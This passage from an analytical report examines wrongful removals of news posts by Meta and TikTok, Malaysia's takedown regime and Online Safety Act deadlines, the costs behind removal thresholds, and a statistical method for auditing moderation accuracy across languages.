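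In January 2025 the page carried two posts about the president's foreign trips, with captions saying the authorities had prohibited media coverage. Two more posts covered an official ceremony and a political conference. Two users reported the page, and a reviewer closed it for hateful conduct and removed the four posts, which nobody had reported. None of the posts attacked anyone, and Meta later agreed that nothing on the page broke its rules.

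The owner appealed all five decisions. Meta reviewed each of the four post appeals twice, using six reviewers in total. One of them was the original reviewer, who was assigned an appeal against their own decision. None of the eight reviews corrected the mistake. Meta's system automatically closed the appeal about the page without anyone reading it.

Meta restored everything after the Board selected the case, and announced this on 1 July 2025. If the reviewer acted soon after the posts appeared, the page had been offline for about five months. Meta could not explain the original decisions. It blamed the failed appeals on reviewers' "lack of concentration due to fatigue" and on a fault in their software that automatically completed any task a reviewer left open when stepping away.

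The eight failures in a row probably had a common cause. If every reviewer had guessed, the chance of all eight being wrong would be 1 in 256. The software fault is a good candidate because it could produce a decision that nobody had made, but Meta didn't say how many of the eight reviews the fault affected.

The Board also found ten other appeals against removals in Somaliland, and Meta confirmed that it had removed all ten posts by mistake. The reviewers were assigned to the Somali market, but that did not prevent the errors. A second review helps only if someone carries it out, has time to think and does not just repeat the first decision.

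### Why some appeals are never read

Meta combines an appeal's severity, virality and likelihood of a violation into a score, and people review the highest-scoring cases first rather than in order of arrival, according to Meta's progress report to the Board for late 2025. Appeals about posts and appeals about pages go into separate queues for each market, and both are ranked on similar criteria.

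Ranking by virality makes sense for posts that are still spreading, because every hour adds to the harm. It works less well for appeals, because a removed post gathers no new views and a story for a small audience had few to begin with. Appeals from a Tamil portal in Malaysia would probably rank low in either a Malaysian queue, behind popular Malay posts, or a Tamil queue, behind posts from India.

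Ranking by likelihood of violation helps reviewers find the worst reported posts quickly, but it makes less sense for appeals. It can put the most obvious mistakes last, because a harmless post that software scores correctly gets low priority. Ranking by severity can also delay a newspaper's appeal when the alleged offence is minor. An outlet accused of selling medicines may wait behind one accused of supporting terrorists, although both have lost their pages.

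A low-ranked appeal may never be read. Suppose 120 appeals reach a queue every day and its reviewers can handle 100. The 20 lowest-ranked are left over, and the next day they compete with 120 new ones. Unless waiting raises an appeal's score, the same ones stay at the bottom until the system closes them.

The Board has asked Meta to prioritize appeals that rely on an exception in the rules, which would help news reports, and to consider ranking appeals higher when the decision led to a restricted account. In an update at the end of 2025, Meta said it was still assessing the first idea and had made the second a long-term project. It also said that its decisions rarely have outsized consequences, such as account restrictions, that its systems don't detect, but the Somaliland page is a counterexample.

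### The extra checks, and who gets them

Meta has several safeguards meant to catch mistakes before they do much damage. The best known is cross-check, which gives some posts, pages and accounts a further review. One branch covers accounts on lists that Meta's staff maintain, and the other uses software to pick cases from anywhere on the platform.

A separate system, Dynamic Multi Review, sends the same case to several reviewers to get a majority decision. Meta also lets some journalists register. Registration mainly protects them against hacking and impersonation, but it can count in favour of adding them to a cross-check list. The table shows how each safeguard performed for the Somali page.

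| Safeguard | How an outlet gets it | What happened in Somaliland |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-check, listed accounts | Meta adds it to a list, considering the type of organisation, past wrongful removals, world events and follower count, among other things | The page was not on a list |
| Cross-check, general | Software selects the case by topic, severity and risk of a mistake | The page got no higher-level review, and Meta could not say why |
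| Dynamic Multi Review | Meta turns it on, depending on severity and the number of reviewers available | On for the post appeals but not for the page or the first decisions |
| Journalist registration | The journalist belongs to a registered news page in an eligible country | Not available in Somalia or Somaliland |

Follower thresholds put outlets in small countries at a disadvantage. Wake Up Singapore's 181,000 followers equal about 3% of Singapore's population. An Indian page would need more than 40 million followers to match that share. The Oversight Board therefore recommended adjusting the thresholds to the size of the market.

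The registration rules exclude many of the people who need help most. Applicants must belong to a news organisation and prove their identity with five bylined articles, a staff biography or a work e-mail address, so a freelancer who runs a page alone doesn't qualify. Meta could not tell the Board how it chooses eligible countries. It also declined to say which East African journalists and media were on its cross-check lists, saying the data could be misinterpreted.

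Outlets can also lose protection, as the Urdu newspaper in Hyderabad did. The Oversight Board noted that a platform-wide update had removed its page from cross-check before Facebook deleted the report on the Taliban. The newspaper then received strikes and lost some features for a story that broke no rule.

### Meta's reply

The Board can order Meta to restore a post, but Meta can decline its broader recommendations. The Board made four recommendations in the Somaliland case. Meta's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs Bundle* (2025), last updated on 13 January 2026, lists three as accepted in part and none as complete.

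The Board wanted one clear guide to the rules for pages. Meta promised to add links and information to its existing page about strikes. The Board also wanted Meta to give page closures priority for an in-house check. Meta agreed to aim for this only when a page, profile or group faces a severe accusation, and said it had to improve the underlying systems first.

The Board also asked Meta to seek out journalists in repressive countries and add them to its lists. Meta said it would add more, but it currently adds journalists after someone warns it that they have suffered wrongful removals or are likely to. A small outlet may therefore be protected only after it has suffered wrongful removals. Meta has not published how many journalists it has added, which the Board had asked for as proof.

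The simplest request was that nobody should judge an appeal against their own decision, and Meta promised only to study whether this was feasible. It said that some of its procedures, including those for removing pages, already ban this, but that a wider ban could cause delays and technical errors. That concern is reasonable when a language has only two or three reviewers on duty, because excluding one might leave nobody to read the appeal. The Board had already said that a shortage of staff was not a sufficient excuse.

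In March 2026 Meta said it had committed to carrying out, or exploring whether it could carry out, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered. That figure seems to include promises like this one, so it is little guide to how many recommendations have changed anything.

### Appeals decided by software

Many users doubt Meta's promise that people make the final decision on appeals against closed accounts. A New York Times investigation, published in Malaysia by The Star as *What happened when Meta used AI to ban accounts* (2026), described users who blamed AI for deleting their accounts and then had to rely on AI to get them back.

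The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud in March, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. Another woman lost her accounts over alleged child abuse material after hackers had seized them. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review.

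Meta replied that its older tools had made all five of the bans the newspaper asked about. If so, the cases are poor evidence about the accuracy of Meta's new language models, but they are more useful for judging appeals, since an innocent user needs a working appeal whichever tool made the mistake.

The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its June 2026 case, mostly from users who said Meta had closed their accounts wrongly or without a reason they understood. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. People with a grievance are more likely to write in, so the comments can't show how common such errors are. But they do point to a weakness, because an appeal that runs the same software on the same post will tend to give the same answer. Even a different model may repeat the mistake, as o3-mini and Gemini often did.

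An appeal needs new information, a different reviewer or, preferably, both. The Board suggested letting users explain themselves in writing and choose a label such as "it's news reporting". For the temple story, the editor could explain that the caption quotes the police. Software should not treat the label as proof, because someone who is actually inciting violence can choose it too. It could, however, use the label to send the case to a human reviewer.

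News pages have run into the same problem. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Oversight Board member Michael McConnell, who wrote that users often find appeals "opaque, impractical or unavailable". The Board treated its June decision as a pilot and made no formal recommendations. On 2 December, it announced another account case, about an Instagram profile showing Romanian fascist leaders, in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

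Even a quick correction can come too late for political news. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Organisers were locked out for several hours after the account became visible again. Meta later said that automated protections had wrongly reacted to a software tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*).

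### Reports by opponents

Hostile users can start this process on purpose. In March 2026 the Ethiopian organisation Inform Africa published an article with complaints from TikTok creators who believed that rivals were mass-reporting them to get their accounts suspended. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*, TikTok replied that the article offered only a few anecdotes and that the company acts on violations, not on the number of reports.

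Even if TikTok is right about this, organised reporting could still work. Reports bring posts to a reviewer or a model, and each review can be wrong. If reviews of harmless posts independently go wrong 1% of the time, a group that gets 100 different posts reviewed has a 63% chance of causing at least one wrongful removal. Reporting the same post 100 times has the same effect only if each report triggers a new review. Platforms can prevent repeat reviews by merging duplicate reports, and Meta's progress report indicates that one report can stand for many in its harassment cases.

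Merging duplicate reports would not have saved the Somali page, because only two people reported it. The Oversight Board considers malicious reports by people linked to the state a significant risk in Somaliland, though it did not say who the two people were. Reports may also be gaining influence, since by late 2025 Meta was describing a company-wide shift from automated detection to user reports. With that shift, software should flag fewer harmless posts on its own, but organised groups get more say over which posts are checked.

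### The case against protected lists

Lists of protected accounts also have drawbacks. Meta designed cross-check partly to prevent mistakes that hurt its business partners, and its lists can include advertisers as well as newspapers and human rights groups. In Malaysia, the government-owned news agency Bernama would be an obvious candidate. A one-person portal that criticises the government would have a weaker claim under criteria that consider follower numbers, although it has fewer ways to get a mistake corrected. The Board has asked Meta to separate protection for human rights from protection for business, and Meta was still assessing this at the end of 2025.

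Influential account holders already get faster treatment. Wallace reports that during Brazil's 2026 election, after the electoral court threatened Meta with daily fines, the company listed human review within two hours for any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. The owner of the Somali page got no review of the closure.

Extra checks can also delay the removal of real violations, since a post may stay up while it waits for a second opinion. A large following makes this delay worse because it spreads a genuine threat further, just as it makes a wrongful removal more harmful. The account in the Board's June case had more than 70,000 followers and had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted on the posts only after she complained to employees she knew. An extra check for established media might also have kept the Batang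 Kali footage, which showed an alleged child assault, online for longer.

A platform could reduce this risk by letting reviewers take down a dangerous clip at once, but asking someone uninvolved in that decision to judge whether the account should also close. Closures are far rarer than removals, so the platform could do this for every news page without keeping a list of favoured ones. After Batang Kali, it might have removed the footage and left the rest of each outlet's reporting online. The second check would not help a newspaper that loses only one harmless court report, because the trial may be over by the time anyone reads the appeal.

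## Missed incitement and official pressure to remove more

Malaysia's general election of 19 November 2022 produced the country's first hung parliament. During the campaign and the deadlock that followed, TikTok users posted videos under hashtags such as #13mei and #13Mei1969, which refer to the riots between Malays and Chinese after the 1969 election. Some videos suggested that the violence could return if Pakatan Harapan, a coalition that includes the mainly Chinese Democratic Action Party (DAP), came to power. The coalition's leader, Anwar Ibrahim, became prime minister on 24 November, and no riots followed.

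For an article in The Conversation (2023), a researcher searched TikTok for party and leader names and found 2,789 videos posted around the election. Of the 679 with more than 1,000 views, 373 contained hateful narratives or propaganda. Videos in Malay attacked the Chinese, and videos in Chinese attacked Malays and Islam. One video told Malay Muslims that voting for Pakatan Harapan was *haram* (forbidden), and another accused the DAP of sympathising with communism. Both were still up on 15 March 2023, four months after the election. The second was in standard Malay, so slang can't explain why it wasn't removed.

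Not all of the 373 videos are missed violations. Platforms generally allow propaganda, and a moderator could reasonably leave up a smear that calls a party communist. Telling Muslims not to vote for a party is a religious claim about politics, and it breaks a hate speech rule only if it attacks people for their race or faith. The search also could not find videos that TikTok had already removed, so it gives no estimate of the share that TikTok caught. According to the article, though, automated systems did block thousands of videos.

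Platforms failed more clearly on the threats of another 13 May. They removed some of this content only after it had spread widely and caused an outcry, according to *Transparent Content Moderation the Key to Responsible Political Discourse*, a Fulcrum commentary by Harris Zainul of the Malaysian think tank ISIS.

### Why a date defeats a classifier

Nothing in the words "13 Mei" is hostile. Harris argues that software missed the videos because the date, without its history, does not suggest incitement. In most of the text that a classifier learns from, 13 May is a birthday or an exam date. Three invented posts show why learning the history would solve only part of the problem:

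- "13 Mei 1969: apa sebenarnya berlaku?" ("13 May 1969: what really happened?") is a history lesson.
- "Polis: Jangan kongsi video 13 Mei" ("Police: Don't share 13 May videos") is news.
- "Jangan lupa 13 Mei" ("Don't forget 13 May") could be a memorial or a threat.

The last post is probably a memorial if a victim's granddaughter writes it in May, but probably a threat if it comes two days after an election from an account that has spent the week abusing Chinese voters. One such post in a thousand might be a threat in an ordinary week, and one in five in the week after the election. A classifier that uses only the text would give the post the same score in both weeks, so the score would be wrong in at least one of them. A current language model can very likely describe what happened in 1969, but to judge this post it still needs the date, the account's history and the pictures in the video.

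If a platform blocked the phrase, people would instead write "13/5", "513" or 五一三, the usual Chinese name for the riots. If 10,000 posts mentioned the date in the week after the election and 2,000 were threats, the block would also remove 8,000 harmless ones, including survivors' accounts, police warnings and news reports about the videos. Some of those posts would be part of the serious public debate over the official death toll, which historians still dispute.

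### Weighing a miss against a wrong removal

Whether the block is worth it depends on how much worse a missed threat is than a wrong removal. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, C_wrong the cost of removing a harmless post and C_miss the cost of leaving up a harmful one. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, because the removal is a mistake only if the post is harmless. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Removal is the cheaper choice when:

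(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_wrong to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss)

| Relative cost of the two errors | Remove when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| A wrong removal costs nine times as much as a miss | 0.9 |
| A wrong removal costs four times as much | 0.8 |
| They cost the same | 0.5 |
| A miss costs three times as much | 0.25 |
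| A miss costs nine times as much | 0.1 |

In the 13 May example p is 0.2, so blocking the phrase makes sense only if a missed threat is more than four times as bad as a wrong removal. Many people would accept that ratio in a week when riots seemed possible, but few would accept it for swearing, so a platform needs a different threshold for each rule. The formula also works only if the scores are calibrated, so a threshold that balances the two errors correctly in English may be wrong in Tamil.

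Sending a post to a reviewer is a third choice. If reviewers always decide correctly and each review costs C_review, review is the cheapest option when p is between C_review ÷ C_miss and 1 − C_review ÷ C_wrong. If a wrong removal costs 9, a miss 1 and a review 0.09, reviewers should see every post with p between 0.09 and 0.99. A short deadline makes reviews more expensive because the company needs readers of every language on duty at night. If the cost of a review rises to 0.45, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.95, and software removes more harmless posts and leaves up more harmful ones.

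### Fines and crises

A company weighs its own costs, which differ from the costs to a newspaper's readers or a threatened minority. Suppose a wrong removal costs the company RM9 (nine ringgit) in complaints and lost business, and a miss costs it RM1, which puts the removal threshold at 0.9. A new law then allows a fine of RM1 million, and the company expects one miss in 100,000 to bring the full fine. This adds RM10 to the average cost of a miss and lowers the threshold to 9 ÷ (9 + 11), or 0.45, although the posts and the classifier have not changed.

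Meta made a change of this kind after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, temporarily lowering the scores at which its software removed posts from the region under several rules, including those on hate speech and incitement. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Meta normally hid comments when its system rated them at least 80% likely to be hostile, and had cut this threshold to 25% for the Palestinian territories. By the cost rule, Meta went from treating a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a missed one to treating a miss as three times as bad, a twelvefold shift. Hiding a comment is milder than deleting a post, and Meta faced a surge of hateful material, so some reduction was defensible.

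But news coverage did suffer. Software removed an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike near Gaza's Al-Shifa hospital and rejected the appeal without human review. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Oversight Board took up the case. In its decision that December, the Board noted that the thresholds had not returned to their earlier levels more than two months after the attack.

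Political pressure can also raise removal thresholds. In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before removing posts. He acknowledged that Meta would catch less harmful content as a result.

### Malaysia's licences and deadlines

Malaysia has moved towards penalising platforms for content they miss. Since January 2025 it has required a licence for social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country, and since 1 January 2026 it has automatically treated every such service as licensed. The Online Safety Act took effect the same day.

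The Act covers nine kinds of harmful content. Platforms must act fastest on the two priority kinds, child sexual abuse material and financial fraud. The deputy head of the regulator, MCMC, told Malay Mail that platforms would have time to evaluate user reports about the other seven before removing anything. Of those seven, the two that matter most for political news are content that may incite violence or terrorism and content that may promote "ill-will, hostility or disturbance of public tranquillity", in the words of *Short Deadlines, Significant Penalties* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown. An accurate story about a racial quarrel could appear to fit the second.

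Platforms have little time to evaluate reports. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Online safety in Malaysia* (2026), a platform has one hour to acknowledge a report and another 12 to make a first assessment. If it doesn't dismiss the report, it must hide the post within four hours and keep it hidden for 24 hours while it looks more closely. If the post is harmless, the platform has four hours to restore it. A reader who reported the invented temple story could therefore get it hidden for about 28 hours even if the platform never found a violation. A user who disputes the outcome can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within seven days.

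Platforms can be fined up to RM1 million for missing these deadlines and face a penalty of up to RM10 million for failing in the Act's main duties. Mayer Brown warns that directors and compliance officers can also be charged personally. Under the Act, platforms must not limit expression unreasonably, and they can be fined for restoring a harmless post too late. But the deadline for restoring a post starts only once the platform decides it is harmless. A platform that wrongly judges a post harmful misses no deadline, so the fines still favour removal.

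Singapore's binding codes require safety systems and annual reports, an approach Mayer Brown contrasts with Malaysia's fixed takedown times. A 2019 Singaporean law on online falsehoods also lets ministers order a correction notice, which usually leaves the original post up so that readers can see both the claim and the government's objection.

### What the regulator asks platforms to remove

Most removals at MCMC's request happen outside the new Act, under an older communications law. The table shows how often platforms complied.

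| Period | Content | Items requested | Items removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | TikTok only | 8,836 | 7,525 | 85% |
| January to early June 2025 | All | 174,473 | 159,518 | 91% |
| January–November 2025 | Racial content | 1,583 | 1,066 | 67% |
| January–February 2026 | All, older law | 115,161 | 103,986 | 90% |
| January–February 2026 | Online Safety Act | 32 | 31 | 97% |

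The figures come from Newswav's *Malaysia Tops List of Governments Worldwide for MOST Requests*, which summarises TikTok's own report; The Vibes' *Social media giants remove over 159,000 harmful posts in Malaysia* and *Regulator receives over 1,500 requests to remove racist content this year* (both 2025); and The Sun Daily's *Malaysia sees 90% compliance with online content takedown requests* (2026).

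Most of MCMC's takedown requests concern gambling or scams. In 2025 it made 293,057 requests about gambling and 102,113 about scams, according to The Sun Daily's *Malaysia sees surge in online content takedown requests* (2026). Requests about offensive content were fewer but more than doubled, from 19,344 in 2024 to 42,027 in 2025, while gambling requests rose by about half. TechNave's *MCMC receives over 200000 content takedown requests in 2026* (2026) reports that 91% of the 203,918 requests made between 1 January and 19 April 2026 concerned gambling or scams, which leaves about 18,000 on other subjects.

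Some categories of removed content are close to politics. In December 2026 The Star reported that platforms had removed 56,491 items of false content and 13,138 hate speech posts at MCMC's request. The Star's *8,540 content related to 3R taken down since 2022* (2026) counts removals between 2022 and April 2026 of content concerning race, religion and royalty, which Malaysians call "3R". Platforms also took down 713 deepfakes of party leaders between January 2025 and mid-September 2026, according to Berita Harian's *713 kandungan imej deepfake babit pemimpin parti politik M’sia diturunkan penyedia khidmat* (2026). The case for removing a faked video of a politician is strong. "False content" is a riskier category, because an official who calls a report false may be its subject.

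A compliance rate of 90% measures how often platforms do what MCMC asks, not how many of the posts broke a law. The 67% for racial content suggests that platforms use more judgment where violations are harder to identify, although MCMC may not have passed on every complaint it received. The totals also don't show how carefully officials check a post before asking for its removal. MCMC put the work behind 345,712 takedowns at 19.7 years of man-hours, according to The Star's *Harmful content takedown requests cost MCMC 19.7 years in man-hours, says Fahmi* (2026). That is half an hour per item if a year includes every hour, or about seven minutes if it includes only working hours.

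### Demands for stricter systems

In April 2024 Malaysia told TikTok and Facebook to submit plans for better monitoring of 3R content, scams and gambling, after MCMC had referred more cases to platforms in three months than in all of 2023 (JURIST's *Malaysia urges TikTok and Meta to monitor harmful social media content* (2024)). In September 2025 police and MCMC summoned TikTok to police headquarters, and communications minister Fahmi Fadzil called the company "weak" (Twentytwo13's *Malaysia blasts TikTok for ‘weak’ enforcement in dealing with harmful content* (2025)). Seven months earlier, he had complained that TikTok's AI went too far when it banned news accounts over the Batang Kali footage. Both complaints could be right, since a classifier can remove too much news and also miss too much abuse.

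On 21 May 2026 MCMC served TikTok with a legal notice over content about the king, Sultan Ibrahim, including AI-generated videos and doctored images linked to an account that falsely claimed a connection with him. MCMC said TikTok had acted too slowly despite earlier warnings, and ordered it to explain its failures and strengthen its moderation, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Malaysia slams ‘grossly offensive, false, menacing and insulting’ TikTok memes* (2026). TikTok did not respond to the AP's request for comment.

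Removing the fake account's videos would cause few errors. A general order to act faster on insults to the king would cause more, because the easiest way to obey it is to lower the removal threshold for any post that mentions him. News reports about the notice would be among the first posts wrongly removed, since they name the king and describe the insults.

### Deadlines in India and Nigeria

India requires faster removal. Its 2021 rules gave platforms 36 hours to remove content after a court order or government notice, and in February 2026 the government cut this to three hours. A platform that misses the deadline can lose its legal immunity for what users post. Officials can send notices through a central portal, Sahyog. The Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the portal in September 2025.

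A three-hour limit for acting on government notices affects news differently from Malaysia's limits for acting on user reports. The notice already names the post, so the platform doesn't need a classifier to find it, but it has less time to check whether the notice is justified. If officials send a notice about a Tamil newspaper's story at midnight, the company needs someone who reads Tamil and knows Indian law before three in the morning, or it will comply without checking.

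Nigeria's technology agency, NITDA, issued a code of practice in 2022 that gives platforms 48 hours to take down unlawful content after a notice from a user or a government agency. The first draft allowed 24 hours. The longer limit leaves time for a Hausa or Igbo reader to look at the post. But platforms also have to consider the risk of being blocked, since the government has already blocked Twitter once.

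### Why outsiders cannot tell who removed a post

When a platform removes a newsroom's story, the newsroom usually sees only a notice citing one of the platform's rules, whether the cause was a classifier, a reader's report or a government request. A government request can therefore go unnoticed. In the first half of 2024, TikTok acted on 7,525 items at Malaysia's request. It recorded 5,296 of them as breaches of local law and 2,229, or three in ten, as breaches of its own guidelines. The people who posted those 2,229 items may have received the same notice as anyone whose video a classifier had flagged.

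Whether a post is blocked in one country or everywhere is a clue to why it was removed. When a platform applies only local law, it often blocks the post in one country, so readers abroad can still open it. If the post has vanished everywhere, the platform has probably applied its own rules, but someone in government may still have reported it. Officials and their supporters can also use the ordinary report button, and those reports don't appear in the platform's count of government requests. Software can make the cause even harder to identify by finding and removing copies of a post that an official had complained about.

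The Online Safety Act provides for a register of MCMC's directions, which people can pay to inspect. The register is unlikely to help much because MCMC rarely uses the Act. In the first two months of 2026, the Act accounted for 32 cases, compared with 115,161 requests under the older law.

MCMC restricted The Coverage Media's Facebook page in June 2026 after public complaints. The portal said it had "no idea" which post caused the restriction and had received no warning from the platform. It then asked readers to vote on the likely cause, according to Malaysiakini's *Online portal The Coverage Media launches poll to 'uncover' MCMC block* (2026).

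Blocks on whole websites are easier to detect, because anyone can compare the result on a Malaysian connection with one abroad. In 2024, technicians noticed that Malaysian internet providers had begun to intercept requests to foreign domain name (DNS) servers, which people had used to get around blocks. The government shelved the plan to reroute these requests that September after an outcry over censorship. Freedom House, an American democracy group, covers the episode in its country report.

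### Claims of censorship, and the denials

Fahmi rejects the charge that MCMC is a political tool. He says people complain to it about cyberbullying, intimate images and scams, and that even a complaint from him might not get a post removed, because the final decision belongs to Facebook or TikTok. He estimates that platforms delete 87% to 92% of what MCMC asks them to (Akmal, 2026, *MCMC alat politik?*). His deputy, Teo Nie Ching, has said that platforms also remove content for their own reasons or after user reports (Marketing-Interactive, *Not all social media content removed on govt's request*).

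The statement about the final decision is true but incomplete. TikTok refused 1,311 of the 8,836 items in early 2024, but companies make these decisions under pressure, because MCMC can fine them under the new Act for ignoring its directions and their directors can face charges. The Act also lets MCMC instruct internet providers to block harmful material hosted elsewhere.

Malaysia sent TikTok 70 removal requests in 2022 and 2,202 in 2023, the first full year of Anwar's government. In the second half of 2023 it sent more than any other country. *Social media censorship surges during Anwar's first year* (Teoh, 2024) reports that critics see the rise as an attempt to silence the opposition. MCMC called this perception inaccurate, according to Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC denies being govt tool to silence criticism* (2024). In August 2025 the ministry told parliament that the removal of 83,511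 TikTok and Telegram posts since 2022 was "not based on political criticism", The Sun Daily reported.

The totals can't settle the dispute, because a government acting against threatening videos would also have sent more requests. Many of the 2022 videos had been threatening, and six states held elections in 2023. Only a list of the posts, showing whom each one criticised, could reveal a bias, and neither MCMC nor the platforms publish one. Harris wanted platforms to do more against racial incitement, but also to disclose more about government requests, because the laws behind them are broad.

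The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected when MCMC threatened in 2023 to take Meta to court over content Meta had failed to remove. In *Malaysia*, the group warned that people would have no way to challenge the removal of their critical posts. The new Act partly addresses this with a tribunal for people aggrieved by MCMC's decisions, though it is less clear whether an informal request counts as a decision.

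The most recent complaint came from the deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, who said on 2 December 2026 that he was the victim of shadow-banning, or limiting the reach of someone's posts without telling them. He said posts about him seemed to be blocked or deleted once they drew a large audience. Fahmi replied that MCMC had no power to order shadow bans and could only request takedowns, and that checks had found no such request, according to Malaysiakini's *Zahid online content missing?* (2026). MCMC said the same day that it had no way to limit the reach of posts, which depends on the platforms' algorithms and policies (Free Malaysia Today's *We don’t shadow-ban social media users, parties, says MCMC* (2026)).

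Zahid offered no evidence, and an ordinary loss of interest among viewers would look much the same. MCMC's denial is plausible but narrow, because a platform that wants to avoid trouble over race, religion and royalty can recommend such posts less often without being asked. Its software may demote a post at a lower score than it needs to remove one. MCMC invited people to submit evidence of shadow-banning through its complaints portal, but the platforms hold the records that would show whether a post had been held back.

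## How to audit a system's accuracy across languages

An auditor with access to a platform's records could relabel a sample of its decisions on Malaysian political news and report separate results for Malay, Chinese, Tamil, English and mixed-language posts. Meta uses relabeling to calculate its worldwide precision figure.

### Choosing the rule and the posts

An audit should test one written rule at a time, because software may enforce one rule far better than another. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the EU between January and June 2025, and 46% of them were spam. Software made 99% of the spam removals, 71% of those under the rule on dangerous organisations, 49% of those for hateful conduct and 11% of those for incitement to violence. A precision figure for all removals would largely reflect accuracy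 on spam, which has little to do with political news.

The auditor also needs the policy wording that applied when the platform acted. Meta replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification" after the consultancy BSR criticised its policies, according to Meta (2024). An auditor who judged posts from 2022 by the newer wording would count some removals as errors even though they followed the rule at the time.

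The auditor next samples removed posts to find wrongful removals and, separately, posts left up to find violations the platform missed. A single random sample would contain too few removals to be useful, since Meta says it removes less than 1% of what people post.

Within each sample, the auditor divides the posts by language and by whether they are news. A language detector can do a first sort, but it struggles with mixed text, so annotators should make the final decision. The auditor needs the posts that aren't news to measure how much news raises the error rate in each language. Suppose 5% of the removals of ordinary English posts are wrong, and 12% of the removals of English news, while the figures for Malay–English mixtures are 8% and 25%. News then raises the error rate by 7 points in English and by 17 points in the mixture, so news and language mixing together add more to the error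 rate than the sum of their separate effects.

Posts that a government asked the platform to remove belong in a separate group, but the platform may not be able to identify them. In December 2025, Meta said it was still building a system to count the posts it removes under its own rules after a government request (Meta, 2025).

### Labelling without knowing the platform's decision

Two local annotators who read every language in a post then judge it against the rule. They need the picture, the account's name and the date, since a post saying "Jangan lupa 13 Mei" means different things in different weeks. They should not see each other's answers, or know whether the platform removed the post, because knowing that could sway them. A third person settles disagreements, and the auditor records the original split.

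The annotators should also be independent of the platform. Meta tests its new AI systems by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, which measures how well the software agrees with the company's own staff. A model that repeated the two Urdu-speaking reviewers' mistake about the Taliban announcement might have passed such a test.

Using AI as the annotator carries a similar risk. In March 2026 Meta said it had begun using AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models remove posts and check the sample, they may miss the same threats, and the published prevalence would be too low.

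### How many posts to label

The number of posts depends on the error rate and on how precisely the auditor wants to know it. Let p be the expected share of removals that are wrong and d the acceptable margin of error. The sample size for each group is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

To estimate a rate of 5% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 1,825 posts (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01²). The 95% means that if many auditors repeated the exercise, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Measuring five groups separately (Malay, Chinese, Tamil, English and mixtures) takes about 9,100 posts.

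| Margin of error | Posts per group if 5% of removals are wrong | Posts per group if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ±2 points | 457 | 865 |
| ±1 point | 1,825 | 3,458 |
| ±0.5 points | 7,300 | 13,830 |

At a minute per post, two annotators would spend about 300 hours between them on 9,100 posts. If they disagreed on a fifth of the posts, the third person would need another 30 hours to review those. That is a modest amount of work for a platform, though auditing news and other posts separately would double it, and the sample of left-up posts would add more.

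A small group needs fewer labels. If the platform removed only 2,000 Tamil news posts in a year, labeling about 955 of them would give the same one-point margin, because the sample would cover nearly half the posts. With a few hundred removals, the auditor can label them all.

Comparing error rates across languages is harder than measuring the rate in one. If two groups each have a margin of one point, the gap between them has a margin of about 1.4 points, so measured rates of 5% and 6% could reflect the same true rate. Five groups also allow ten comparisons. Even if the software were equally accurate in every language, at least one pair would appear to differ at the usual 95% standard nearly 30% of the time. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand which comparison matters most, or require stronger evidence for each.

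### Correcting for labelling mistakes

Annotators make mistakes too, and these change the result in a predictable way. In an audit of removed posts, sensitivity is the share of truly wrong removals that the annotators mark as wrong. Specificity is the share of correct removals that they mark as correct. The corrected rate is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

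Suppose annotators with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 mark 10% of removals as wrong. The corrected error rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 removals, about 59 would really be wrong, and the annotators would find 53 of them. They would also mark 47 of the 941 correct removals as wrong, so nearly half of the 100 removals they marked would be correct.

To estimate the annotators' sensitivity and specificity, a small expert panel has to carefully judge some of the same posts in each language. Suppose 5% of removals are wrong in both Malay and Tamil, and sensitivity is 0.90 in both, but specificity is 0.97 for the Malay annotators and 0.90 for the Tamil ones. The uncorrected error rates would be about 7% for Malay and 14% for Tamil, so Tamil removals would seem to be wrong twice as often.

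The correction also widens the margin of error. With 1,825 posts, the corrected estimate of 5.9% has a margin of about 1.6 points. If the panel estimated specificity from only 400 posts, that adds about 2.4 points of uncertainty, more than the main sample does. Past a certain point, money is better spent checking the annotators than labelling more posts.

A change in how reviewers label content can look like a change in the content itself. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples.

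Labelling mistakes matter most in the sample of posts the system left up, where violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rule and the annotators have a specificity of 0.95, they will label about 50 harmless posts as violations for every real one. The formula can't produce a useful estimate from these labels, because the margin of error would be many times larger than the violation rate itself. The panel therefore has to recheck every post in this sample that the annotators mark as a violation.

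### Weighting back to real traffic

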